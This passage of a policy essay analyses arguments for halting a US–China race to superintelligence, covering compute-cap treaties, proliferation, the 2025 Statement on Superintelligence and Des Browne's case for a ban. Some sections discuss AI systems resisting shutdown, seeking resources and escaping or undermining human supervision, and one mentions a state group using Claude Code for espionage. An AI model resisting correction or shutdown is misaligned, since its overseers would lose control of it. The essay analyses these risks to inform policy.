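At a 20% risk of losing control, neither state would gain by cheating on the deal, so inspectors would mainly have to reassure each side that the other had stopped. A should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that B is secretly racing is below 60%. At a 10% risk, A would need to be more than 90% sure that B had stopped. If the risk is below about 9%, racing alone has a positive expected score, and A does better by racing whatever B does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A deal would then need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

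The decision to hold back also depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. An American official might rate a controlled Chinese victory at −80 instead of −10. At a 20% risk, that official should hold back only if more than 75% sure that China has stopped.

The two governments may not believe in the same risk. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The essay put threats to social stability first and cyberthreats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese opinion on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down and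 that some may read it as the journal's own view. If China's leaders privately put the risk at 5%, they would see a reason to race even if America stopped.

The case for a unilateral halt is stronger if competition makes both states careless. Suppose the risk stays at 20% with one racer but rises to 30% with two, because each skips safety tests to keep up. If both race, each now scores −30. If A holds back while B races, A still scores −28, so whatever B does, A does slightly better by holding back. This depends on B becoming more careful once it is racing alone. If B's risk stays at 30%, A scores −37 by holding back and should race.

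Beall's own view is bleaker than the example because he thinks nobody can win the race, so neither side can score 10. In his May talk he said that nobody currently knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. If loss of control were certain, A would score −100 whenever B raced, so A would gain nothing by racing and could not save itself by stopping.

### How a lead spreads to others

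The example has only two states and assumes the winner keeps what it builds. Beall doubts that America can keep its technology to itself. He is concerned about proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, groups or individuals.

Theft is the most direct route. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run it, which is one reason Beall wants to stop chip smuggling.

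Some companies also release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Beall told the committee that Chinese laboratories take these American models and improve them on the chips they already have, so that open release and chip controls are "working at cross purposes". He wants the government to set a capability limit above which developers may not publish a model, but he did not propose a specific level.

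A rival can also imitate a closed model by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that DeepSeek had done this with American models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that it almost certainly did. Sometimes a rival can simply use the closed model itself. Dodge and Hochberg write that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, though only around four of the intrusions worked. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote this part of their paper, but Anthropic had published its own account of the campaign.

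Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified beside Beall and called AI a proliferation problem "as much as one of great power competition". He said that DeepSeek's models had the same dangerous abilities as American models but lacked their safeguards. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Clark had a commercial interest in making this claim, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, whoever made it.

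Thomas Mahnken, a defence scholar and the third witness, explained that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because the controlled materials and knowledge were well defined and few people had them. AI is harder to contain on both counts. Proliferation also adds to the risk of losing control, because each new owner can make its own mistake. If five groups each ran a copy of a dangerous system and each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 41%.

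All this limits how useful a lead is. In his May talk Beall said that China had "erased our lead", but in the next sentence he said that DeepSeek's models matched what American ones could do some months before, which implies that the United States still had a short lead. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first previewed the model it roughly matched. If rivals need only months to catch up, a laboratory that stops for half a year to test a dangerous system may find that someone else has released a similar one.

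A lead of a few months can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It restricted access to selected organisations, which could repair their software first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the spread of the ability to find such flaws. They are probably right, but defenders need the delay. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on the blog Noahpinion, proposes extending America's lead over China partly to allow more time to manage risks.

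R1 is a single case and may be a poor guide to superintelligence. If a company kept its best system secret, rivals would have no answers from it to imitate. The recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect could also make a four-month lead matter far more.

Imitation gives the leader some reason to slow down as well. Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" whose innovation system relies on the work of others. If he is right, American laboratories show Chinese ones what to build when they race ahead, and an American pause would slow China somewhat. It would not stop China, because Chinese laboratories also do original research. Imitation therefore makes a unilateral halt less harmful than the −28 in the example, but still not safe.

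### Whether the two races can be separated

Beall warned in his May talk that confusing the two races "invites catastrophe". But the same companies are in both, using the same chips and often the same models. Clark told the committee that the competition with China "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning computing power, and Beall agreed. Clark also said that America could win the race to build AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center". Such a system would put its owner ahead in the commercial and military race by making it rich and helping an army plan and design weapons. It would also do AI research, and could build the next, more dangerous system.

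Meta is an example of how close the two races have become. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, expects forthcoming models to automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. If a company's ordinary research leads to superintelligence, it does not need a separate programme to pursue it.

Beall told the committee that very capable AI might invent new missiles or missile defences and upset the strategic balance. If the United States achieved this without superintelligence, it would be succeeding in the race he wants it to win, but China might still see a threat to its nuclear deterrent. The escalation argument is based on that fear.

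Beall does not always draw the line between the two races in the same place. In the May talk he described the dangerous race as one towards "artificial superintelligence or AGI itself", but in his written testimony he mentions only superintelligence. Several large companies say that AGI is their goal, so if AGI belongs to the dangerous race, the commercial race that Beall wants America to win excludes the main product its laboratories are trying to sell.

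Members of Congress also conflated the two races. Beall had said that superintelligence built by any nation could cause a crisis. Representative Dusty Johnson took him to mean that losing the race could cause one, and concluded, "We have got to win". Beall did not correct him. Ritchie Torres called for a Manhattan Project because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Beall sees the distinction as a reason for restraint in one race, but members at the hearing could easily have heard only the call to win.

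The best reply to the objection is that the civilian and military uses of a technology can be separated. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the 3–5% that most power reactors use or to the roughly 90% typical of bombs. Inspectors can measure the enrichment and count the material even though they cannot see a government's intentions. These checks let countries trade in nuclear power while trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

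Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison. They point out that some of the technology and trained staff that America shared under its 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal ended up in weapons programmes. They also argue that AI has nothing like an enrichment level, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory".

Dodge and Hochberg are right about how people use a finished model, and a treaty that tried to ban harmful uses would be very hard to verify. Beall's deal would only have to stop either side from creating a much more capable system, which at present takes large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to deny those chips to China. If officials can trace chips well enough to deny them to a rival, they should be able to trace many of them for a treaty. But America can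 restrict exports without Chinese cooperation, while it cannot inspect a data centre in China without it. Current controls also leak. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

### What a dividing line would have to measure

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that sets out one possible line based on computing power. It would cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were used. The Chip Security Act, which Moolenaar introduced and Beall endorsed at the hearing, would require location checks on advanced chips to prevent smuggling. The same checks could help verify compliance with a treaty.

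A cap on calculations would be vulnerable to the better algorithms that Arnold worries about, so a limit that was safe in 2025 might be much too high a few years later. The draft acknowledges that new development methods could weaken the cap, and it would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. That ban would solve part of this problem, but it would be harder to verify than the cap.

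Representative Nathaniel Moran asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall instead said that the danger starts when a system as capable as a person can build itself and its successors. An American system that crossed that line would be just as dangerous, so Beall's answer fits his view that the superintelligence race is not an ordinary contest between nations.

To apply it, inspectors would have to find out how much of the design, training and testing of new models was being done by AI systems, and whether people still reviewed each step. They would also need tests of whether a system accepts correction and allows people to shut it down. Much of this information is in records that laboratories treat as trade secrets. Neither American nor Chinese companies would want the other country's inspectors to read them.

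If a company automates its research one task at a time, there may also be no clear moment when the system begins to build its successor. Negotiators would have to pick one, for example by banning training runs that no person had designed or approved. A company could comply by having someone sign a plan they did not understand. Danzig saw the same weakness in keeping a human in the loop of a weapon.

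Some Chinese laboratories are already trying to do what Beall wants to forbid. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He also has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with that outlook might do what Beall wants to forbid without thinking it was racing to superintelligence.

### What China would want in return

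Even a measurable line would not produce a deal unless both governments preferred a deal to racing. Beall wants to restrict China's access to chips, beat it commercially and militarily, and negotiate with it about superintelligence. Chinese negotiators have tried to link these subjects. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the United States brought technical experts to the two countries' 2024 AI talks in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted America to lift its export controls.

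Carnegie advises Washington to reject any exchange of chips for safety promises, and Beall's first pillar supports the same position. But China may then ask what it would gain, and Kissinger and Allison's duopoly faced the same difficulty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good inspections would not help if one side found the division of benefits unacceptable.

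Beall responds that both countries would gain by avoiding loss of control, and he has tried to make that case in China. In April 2026 he spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly, a former official on the National Security Council staff, and Karson Elmgren, a researcher on China. Kelly and colleagues say they found a basis for structured dialogue. They travelled as private citizens and name no Chinese official who agreed to anything. The visit is therefore evidence that some people in China will discuss the problem, but not that the Chinese government would accept inspections.

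Beall still wants the United States to win the other race. Six days before he reached Shanghai, he warned House members that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

In the example, each state gains 20 points by moving from a race to a deal, even if neither gives the other any chips. That gain would give China a reason to agree even if it remained behind commercially. But Beijing would see no such gain if its leaders thought loss of control was very unlikely. The former officers who want to win the race also doubt that China would stop even if it signed a deal.

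## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its security signatories

Beall told Congress in June 2025 that a deal with China on superintelligence might follow if both sides could verify it. The 30-word statement he signed that October does not mention verification, China or any other country, and former officials with quite different views on China could sign it.

### What the signatories agreed to

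The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the second is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or judge whether the conditions have been met.

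The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is stricter than a ban on selling or releasing it. Under this prohibition, a company could not build such a system in a sealed laboratory and then test whether it was safe.

The statement's short preamble describes AI tools favorably and lists the worries that superintelligence has raised, from people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedom to "national security risks" and human extinction. It does not rank these worries or explain the security risks, so a retired admiral and an actor could sign for very different reasons.

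The institute has been inconsistent about what it wants to prohibit. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), changes the preamble's "essentially all" cognitive tasks to "most". A system that beat every specialist at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. The preamble is the better guide to what signatories agreed to, because they saw it when they signed.

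In a March 2023 letter, the same institute had asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. None of the major companies paused, and the letter's most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding an AI company at the time, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The 2025 statement would not restrict today's models, but it has no expiry date, so companies would have to give up less at first and possibly much more later.

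One signatory, the blogger thezvi, pointed out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This argument is a fair reply to people who think superintelligence is far away, but it would not reassure a company that expects to build it soon.

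### The date and the number of signatures

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, and Fortune (2025) covered it that day. The dates on the institute's own pages are unreliable. The press release is now dated 27 March 2026, although it still describes the launch as happening "today", and the institute's list of open letters dates the statement to 22 September 2025.

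The early signatories were a small group of mostly prominent people. AFP reported more than 700 in its launch story, carried by SpaceDaily, and Fortune reported more than 1,000. The institute then collected signatures from the general public. The total was 32,214 when thezvi wrote about the statement, and more than 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest count is 134,015, on the institute's list of open letters.

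The institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names it publishes. It checks some signatories further, such as by contacting them directly. These precautions are sensible because pranksters added false names to the 2023 letter, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But the total of 134,015 signatures shows only that the statement is popular with people who sign petitions, and the institute has publicised only a few signatories who are former security officials.

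### What Mullen and Rice have said

Mike Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, from October 2007 to September 2011. The chairman is the president's chief military adviser but does not command forces in the field. In 2010, fifteen years before he signed the statement, Mullen urged the Senate to ratify New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's.

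The press release includes no comment from him, so it doesn't show whether that record explains his signature. By signing, he endorsed a conditional prohibition, but that doesn't show which of the preamble's worries he shares, how likely he thinks a disaster is, or whether he would want America to stop before China did.

Susan Rice was ambassador to the United Nations from 2009 to 2013 and Obama's national security adviser from July 2013 to January 2017. She ran Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council from 2021 to May 2023, so she was in government when ChatGPT appeared.

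As national security adviser, Rice went to Beijing in August 2015 to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. During that visit the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. Her experience could support the view that Beijing will negotiate about technology or that it will cheat. The press release includes no comment from her on superintelligence.

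She did sign a second document, a March 2026 declaration that repeats both conditions for ending the prohibition, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its other demands include an off switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated material and criminal penalties for some executives, and it rejects legal personhood for AI. The page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute among other organisations.

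Rice's second signature makes it less likely that she signed the first time without much thought. It does not show why she signed, or that she feels strongly about every demand in a document that also covers AI companions and children's mental health.

### Wolfsthal, Beall and the rest of the list

Jon Wolfsthal was senior director for arms control and nonproliferation on the National Security Council staff from 2014 to 2017, when Rice ran it. The press release gives his White House title without dates, so a reader could mistake him for a serving official. Wolfsthal does give a reason for his position. He objects to treating the debate as a fight between "so called doomers and optimists" and thinks advanced AI is a problem for all of humanity. He thinks nobody should unleash a technology that could be smarter, faster and as lethal as humanity until its developers and funders know it cannot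 escape human control.

This is a loss-of-control argument, and it puts the burden of proof on the companies. It also differs from the statement he signed. Wolfsthal writes about AGI, which many people expect to arrive before superintelligence. The word "unleashed" suggests he is thinking mainly about release, while the statement prohibits development. He also doesn't mention public support. His comment is good evidence that a former arms-control official fears losing control of AI, but weaker evidence that he would defend each condition in the statement.

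Beall's comment is shorter and more moral in tone than his testimony about two races with China, and it makes a much weaker security case. He argues that when researchers warn of extinction and technology executives build "doomsday bunkers", prudent people should listen. He says superintelligence without proper safeguards could be the "ultimate expression of human hubris". The researchers' warnings are relevant, but the bunkers are weak evidence. Rich people were buying shelters long before ChatGPT, and a shelter useful in a pandemic or a nuclear war might not help against a hostile superintelligence.

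The press release does not mention Des Browne, who argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control (Browne, 2026). The press release also does not name any former head of an intelligence agency. Such a signatory would have helped the campaign because intelligence agencies would have to find out whether a rival was secretly breaking the ban.

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, is a borderline case. He was a naval officer for several years when he was young and sat on the National Security Council's principals committee for about ten weeks in 2017. But he spent most of his career in finance, media and politics, and the press release lists him as a media figure. Counting him as a former security official would make the group look broader without adding much relevant experience.

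Campaigners have sometimes described the group loosely. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, wrote that he had done so along with "hundreds of other prominent NatSec leaders", AI scientists, politicians and founders. He probably meant hundreds of people across all these categories, but the wording could suggest hundreds of national-security leaders alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cited the signatures of Bannon, Mullen and Rice as evidence of "growing political momentum" behind an international ban. He also cited firmer evidence, including a bill that Alex Sobel had introduced in the British Parliament and legislation that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced in the United States. These show that politicians will spend time on the issue, whereas Mullen's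 signature on an open letter from the previous autumn does not show that he is campaigning for legislation.

### How the organisers built the coalition

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wanted to take the argument beyond AI researchers. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," he told CBS News. At the launch, the institute presented evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and several Nobel laureates alongside the computer scientists. It later reported that seven former members of Congress from both parties had signed the statement, as had researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

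CBS News explains the presence of Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to the Make America Great Again movement at a time when White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Mullen was useful to the organisers in a similar way because he had served presidents of both parties. Rice is a more partisan figure, and many Republicans have disliked her since 2012, when she defended the Obama administration's first account of the attack on the American mission in Benghazi.

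Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because each felt an "irresistible pressure" to avoid being overtaken. He aimed to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government intervened. According to Gizmodo, the institute published the statement with comments from people who had not signed it, including the AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI.

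Tegmark's plan depends on the American government, so a list of conservative signatories was only a first step. A year later, he could point to some sympathy inside the administration. Miotti quotes Vice President JD Vance as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The coalition drew support from both parties, but it did not change Trump's own policy of racing.

The institute also funds some of the organisations that report on it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher. The disclosure is proper, and the funding doesn't change the fact that Mullen and Rice signed. It matters more when such an outlet judges how important the signatures are.

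### The poll

The institute published an American opinion poll with the statement. It had surveyed 2,000 adults, and the press release gives three main results:

| View of respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Support the current state of unregulated development | 5% |
| Want robust regulation | 73% |
| Think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable | 64% |

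For a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the 64% is about two percentage points, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording of the questions could have influenced it, however. The press release refers to "scientific agreement" about safety, while in the Future of Life Institute's published summary of the results, respondents want development to wait until superhuman AI is "proven" safe. Proof is a higher standard than agreement, and many people would find it hard to object to either. Respondents might have answered differently if told that China might continue while America waited.

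Tegmark overstated his own figures when he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted from 100% the 5% who support fast, unregulated development. The other 95% include people with no opinion and people who might accept a race under stricter rules. The 64% is the more relevant figure, and it is still a clear majority.

The poll also shows why the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, would be hard to apply. If 64% want to wait, public buy-in was clearly absent in October 2025, but the statement doesn't specify how much support would count as "strong". It could mean a bare majority in one poll or a large majority over several years. The statement also doesn't specify whose support counts, though people in every country would face the risk. A company that wanted the ban lifted could advertise heavily and then commission its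 own poll.

### Is it a ban without a mechanism?

Critics soon pointed out that the statement contains no plan. According to thezvi, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called it counterproductive and silly. He thought any practical version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

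Tegmark answered that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". British history supports him on that point, because people who opposed the practice in principle did not need to know the age limit in advance. The Factory Act of 1833, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and created a small force of inspectors, came after decades of argument and several weaker laws.

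Ball replied that a child-labour law is far easier to carry out, and he is right about that as well. Britain could protect children in Lancashire while mills abroad went on employing them, but a ban on superintelligence might fail completely if one country ignored it. The security signatories are more open to this criticism than the actors and clergy, because people expect a former national security adviser to have thought about countries cheating. Still, the objection applies only to relying on the statement by itself. Someone can reasonably state a goal first and negotiate the means later, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in reply to Ball.

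Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Few people call drug regulation a ban on medicine, though it bars companies from selling a new drug until they have shown a regulator that it is safe and effective.

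But a drug company may make a medicine and test it on volunteers before approval, whereas the statement would stop developers before they had a superintelligence to test. The statement also requires public support, which is not a safety measure and has no equivalent in drug approval. Russell's description fits the first condition much better than the second. The statement also uses the word "prohibition".

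### Who would decide that scientists agree?

There is no test for "broad scientific consensus". Anyone judging whether it had been reached would have to decide whether to poll only AI researchers or also security specialists, whether to count employees of AI companies, and what level of agreement was enough. Researchers disagree widely about the risk. A 95% threshold might let a small minority keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, whereas a 60% threshold could allow it to be lifted while a very large number of experts still expected disaster.

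Governments have dealt with a similar problem in climate policy. Hundreds of scientists assess published research for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and state how confident they are in their findings. States could create a similar panel for AI. Its job would be harder, because climate scientists can compare their models with more than a century of temperature records, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. The panel would have to extrapolate from weaker systems, which might behave differently.

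One reader of thezvi's post objected that no technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, would have met the two conditions. This is mostly true of public support, since many useful inventions frightened people at first. The objection is less persuasive about safety, because engineers learned to build safer cars after early ones crashed, and those crashes did not threaten everyone. If loss of control over superintelligence could not be undone, developers would get no second attempt. People who think such a loss is unlikely or correctable have much less reason to accept the safety condition. thezvi doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and he would accept a very low risk.

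### What enforcement would involve

The draft treaty to cap the computing power used in training shows how many rules and institutions a prohibition could need. It came out in November 2025, three weeks after the statement, so nobody who signed the statement at its launch was endorsing the treaty. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and says the delay could last for decades.

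The cap would be 10²⁴ calculations per training run, and inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to 10²². That cap is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but no company could train a new one at the scale that is now normal. Krishnan's phrase "Stop AI" misdescribes the statement, but it would be a more accurate description of the draft.

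The draft's limit is so low because nobody knows how many calculations superintelligence would need, and better algorithms could make it possible within a higher limit. The low limit provides a margin of safety but rules out a good deal of useful AI. The statement doesn't address that trade-off, and its signatories could easily disagree about it.

The treaty would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia processor that many laboratories used in 2023 and 2024, and to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen chips sounds like a tiny number, but a rough calculation explains the choice:

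1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in training, and developers usually get about 40% of that.
2. Sixteen of them therefore perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second.
3. At that rate they would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴.

An owner who stayed just under the registration limit would be too slow to matter. But someone who secretly linked 100 such groups could reach the cap in about 18 days, or longer if the links between them were slow. So inspectors would have to trace individual chips from the factory on, as well as watch large buildings. Chip smuggling shows how difficult this would be, though a treaty would at least give both governments a reason to help.

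A retired officer might support the statement but reject the draft's measures. Mullen accepted inspections of nuclear weapons under New START, but those inspections covered a limited number of military bases. The draft would expose private data centres to foreign scrutiny and restrict scientists' research. Neither Mullen nor Rice endorsed such a system by signing the 30-word statement.

### Would a ban give governments too much power?

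Ball's deeper objection is that a working ban might be worse than none. To stop everyone from building superintelligence, states would need a global body with what thezvi, summarising Ball's and Krishnan's view, calls "essentially unchecked power". Ball particularly objected to the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence was safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had demanded that nobody ever build it, because he could not see how existing research could continue under a conditional ban.

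The condition is a problem even for people who trust governments more than Ball does. Somebody has to do the research that persuades scientists that superintelligence would be safe. If private laboratories may not do it, the obvious candidate is a state or international project. Its researchers would know more than anyone else about how to build superintelligence, and the project might be the first to receive permission. A policy meant to keep the technology from reckless companies could then leave one government, or a few, in sole possession of it.

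Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised by this reaction. He had assumed the organisers added the condition to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Alexander asked why the global body that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing, in which case someone would build superintelligence as soon as it became possible. Another respondent pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without giving a single authority total power.

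Existing treaties support that last reply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material in many countries, but they have no army and no bombs. The draft treaty is similar, since it restricts every member's training runs. Its inspectors could examine data centres. A government could abuse that power to steal trade secrets or harass a competitor, but this is much less dangerous than owning a superintelligence.

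The nuclear comparison doesn't show how to end the ban, because the agency was never meant to choose who should build the next bomb. If scientists and the public agreed to superintelligence, states would still have to decide who could build it first and who could use it. As in the escalation argument, each government would fear that another would gain a permanent advantage, even if everyone agreed the system was safe. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly could meet the statement's first condition and still leave every other state at that owner's mercy.

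## Des Browne's case for a ban: loss of state control

Des Browne bases his case for a ban on the assumption that a superintelligence would obey nobody, including the government that paid for it. If he is right, states have less reason to compete to build one first, because the winner would not control it.

### From nuclear weapons to weapons that learn

As Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, Browne was responsible for its forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and for its nuclear weapons. He defended the plan to replace Britain's Trident missile submarines, which the House of Commons approved in March 2007. A year later he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Britain would host a meeting of nuclear-weapons laboratories to study how to verify disarmament. He later became vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Browne has therefore supported keeping nuclear weapons while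 negotiating about them, and he needs a reason to treat superintelligence differently.

In 2023 Browne sat on the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a former chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, told the committee that autonomous weapons were nothing new, citing a torpedo from 1897. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Browne accepted that nobody controls a ballistic missile as it falls back from space. He was more interested in weapons that learn as they operate and might respond differently to the same question from one day to the next. Durrant-Whyte replied that AI was applied statistics with more data and computing power, and that its progress was "a straight line". Mark Sedwill, a former national security adviser who sat on the board of the arms company BAE Systems, thought the change would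 be bigger if a state handed its whole command system to an algorithm.

At that stage Browne was asking about weapons, not about whether anyone should build more capable AI. He signed the 2025 Statement two years later. That December he helped lead a campaign by British parliamentarians, which warned that superintelligence could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons", according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The wording is the campaign's. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which he endorsed, calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, not a ban.

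On 26 January 2026 Browne asked a minister in the Lords whether existing regulators were adequate, and suggested that a lack of rules can hold innovation back. The minister replied that the government was giving regulators the skills and information they needed, according to *Superintelligent AI* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Browne had already signed a call for prohibition, so his milder requests that winter probably reflect what he thought ministers might accept.

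### The argument of his 2026 essay

In June 2026 Browne made the full case in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. RUSI, the Royal United Services Institute, is a defence think tank in London, and it published the essay as his own view. He wrote it as he was retiring from the House of Lords, which means giving up his vote on any ban. He reasons as follows:

1. A nuclear weapon is an instrument. It cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. A superintelligence could do all of these things, so it would be an agent and a threat in its own right.
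2. Scientists have no technical means in sight of controlling AI that is more intelligent than people.
3. Anyone who built a superintelligence would therefore lose control of it along with everyone else, and all states would lose their sovereignty.
4. No state has an interest in that happening, whoever builds the system.
5. Britain should prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it globally.

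Browne appeals to governments' self-interest throughout. A government could accept his argument without trusting its rivals or caring about other countries' citizens, but it would have to believe that controlling superintelligence is impossible or nearly so.

### Instrument or agent

Browne's contrast works well for nuclear weapons but less well for pathogens and computer worms, which copy themselves and can spread far beyond their intended target. However, pathogens and worms don't make plans, as the system Browne fears would.

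Browne writes that superintelligent systems "would be capable" of resisting shutdown, and concludes that people would be handing control to the weapon itself. To reach that conclusion, he also needs a reason to think the systems would use this ability. Superintelligence is usually defined by a system's abilities alone, so a superintelligent system might be better than anyone at designing its own successor and still do so only when asked.

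Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, said in a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 that a system pursuing almost any long-term goal might learn that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it succeed (Hansard, 2026). It is therefore plausible, though not certain, that a system would resist human control even if nobody designed it to be hostile. This applies mainly to systems that people give long-term goals, and AI companies have commercial reasons to build those.

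States could also lose control of an AI system without it resisting anyone. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people supervising it, from passive loss of control, in which those people stop supervising it properly. They might find its decisions too fast or too opaque to check, trust it too much, or automate more than is wise because their competitors do.

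Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, is more worried about this passive loss of control. She told the Lords on 8 January that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible", according to Hansard (2026). Her example was a £240 million contract the Ministry of Defence had just awarded Palantir, an American software company, to help with critical operational decisions. If Britain cannot inspect such systems or switch suppliers, she argued, it loses some sovereignty long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

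Browne calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI. That claim is too strong, because a ban on superintelligence would not affect the Palantir contract in Kidron's example. Passive loss of control is a good argument for audits and better procurement but a weak one for a ban.

### What the Trinity calculation showed

To show how unusual the present danger is, Browne compares it with the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some of the scientists had worried that the test could ignite the atmosphere. In his account, they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead, whereas today's AI scientists "are telling us the opposite".

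The historical record supports the outline of his story. At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Hans Bethe worked through the problem and soon concluded that this would not happen.

The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. In a later Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses were larger at every temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. The margin was narrowest at temperatures far above any that the bombs of the time could produce in a large volume of air, and even there the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. That figure left out another form of energy loss, which made the margin wider.

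Browne leaves out some complications. The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, though Bethe and others had done earlier versions of the calculation. It also recommended more work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were limited. The physicists did not agree on a probability either. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later denied that the question had ever been one of probability.

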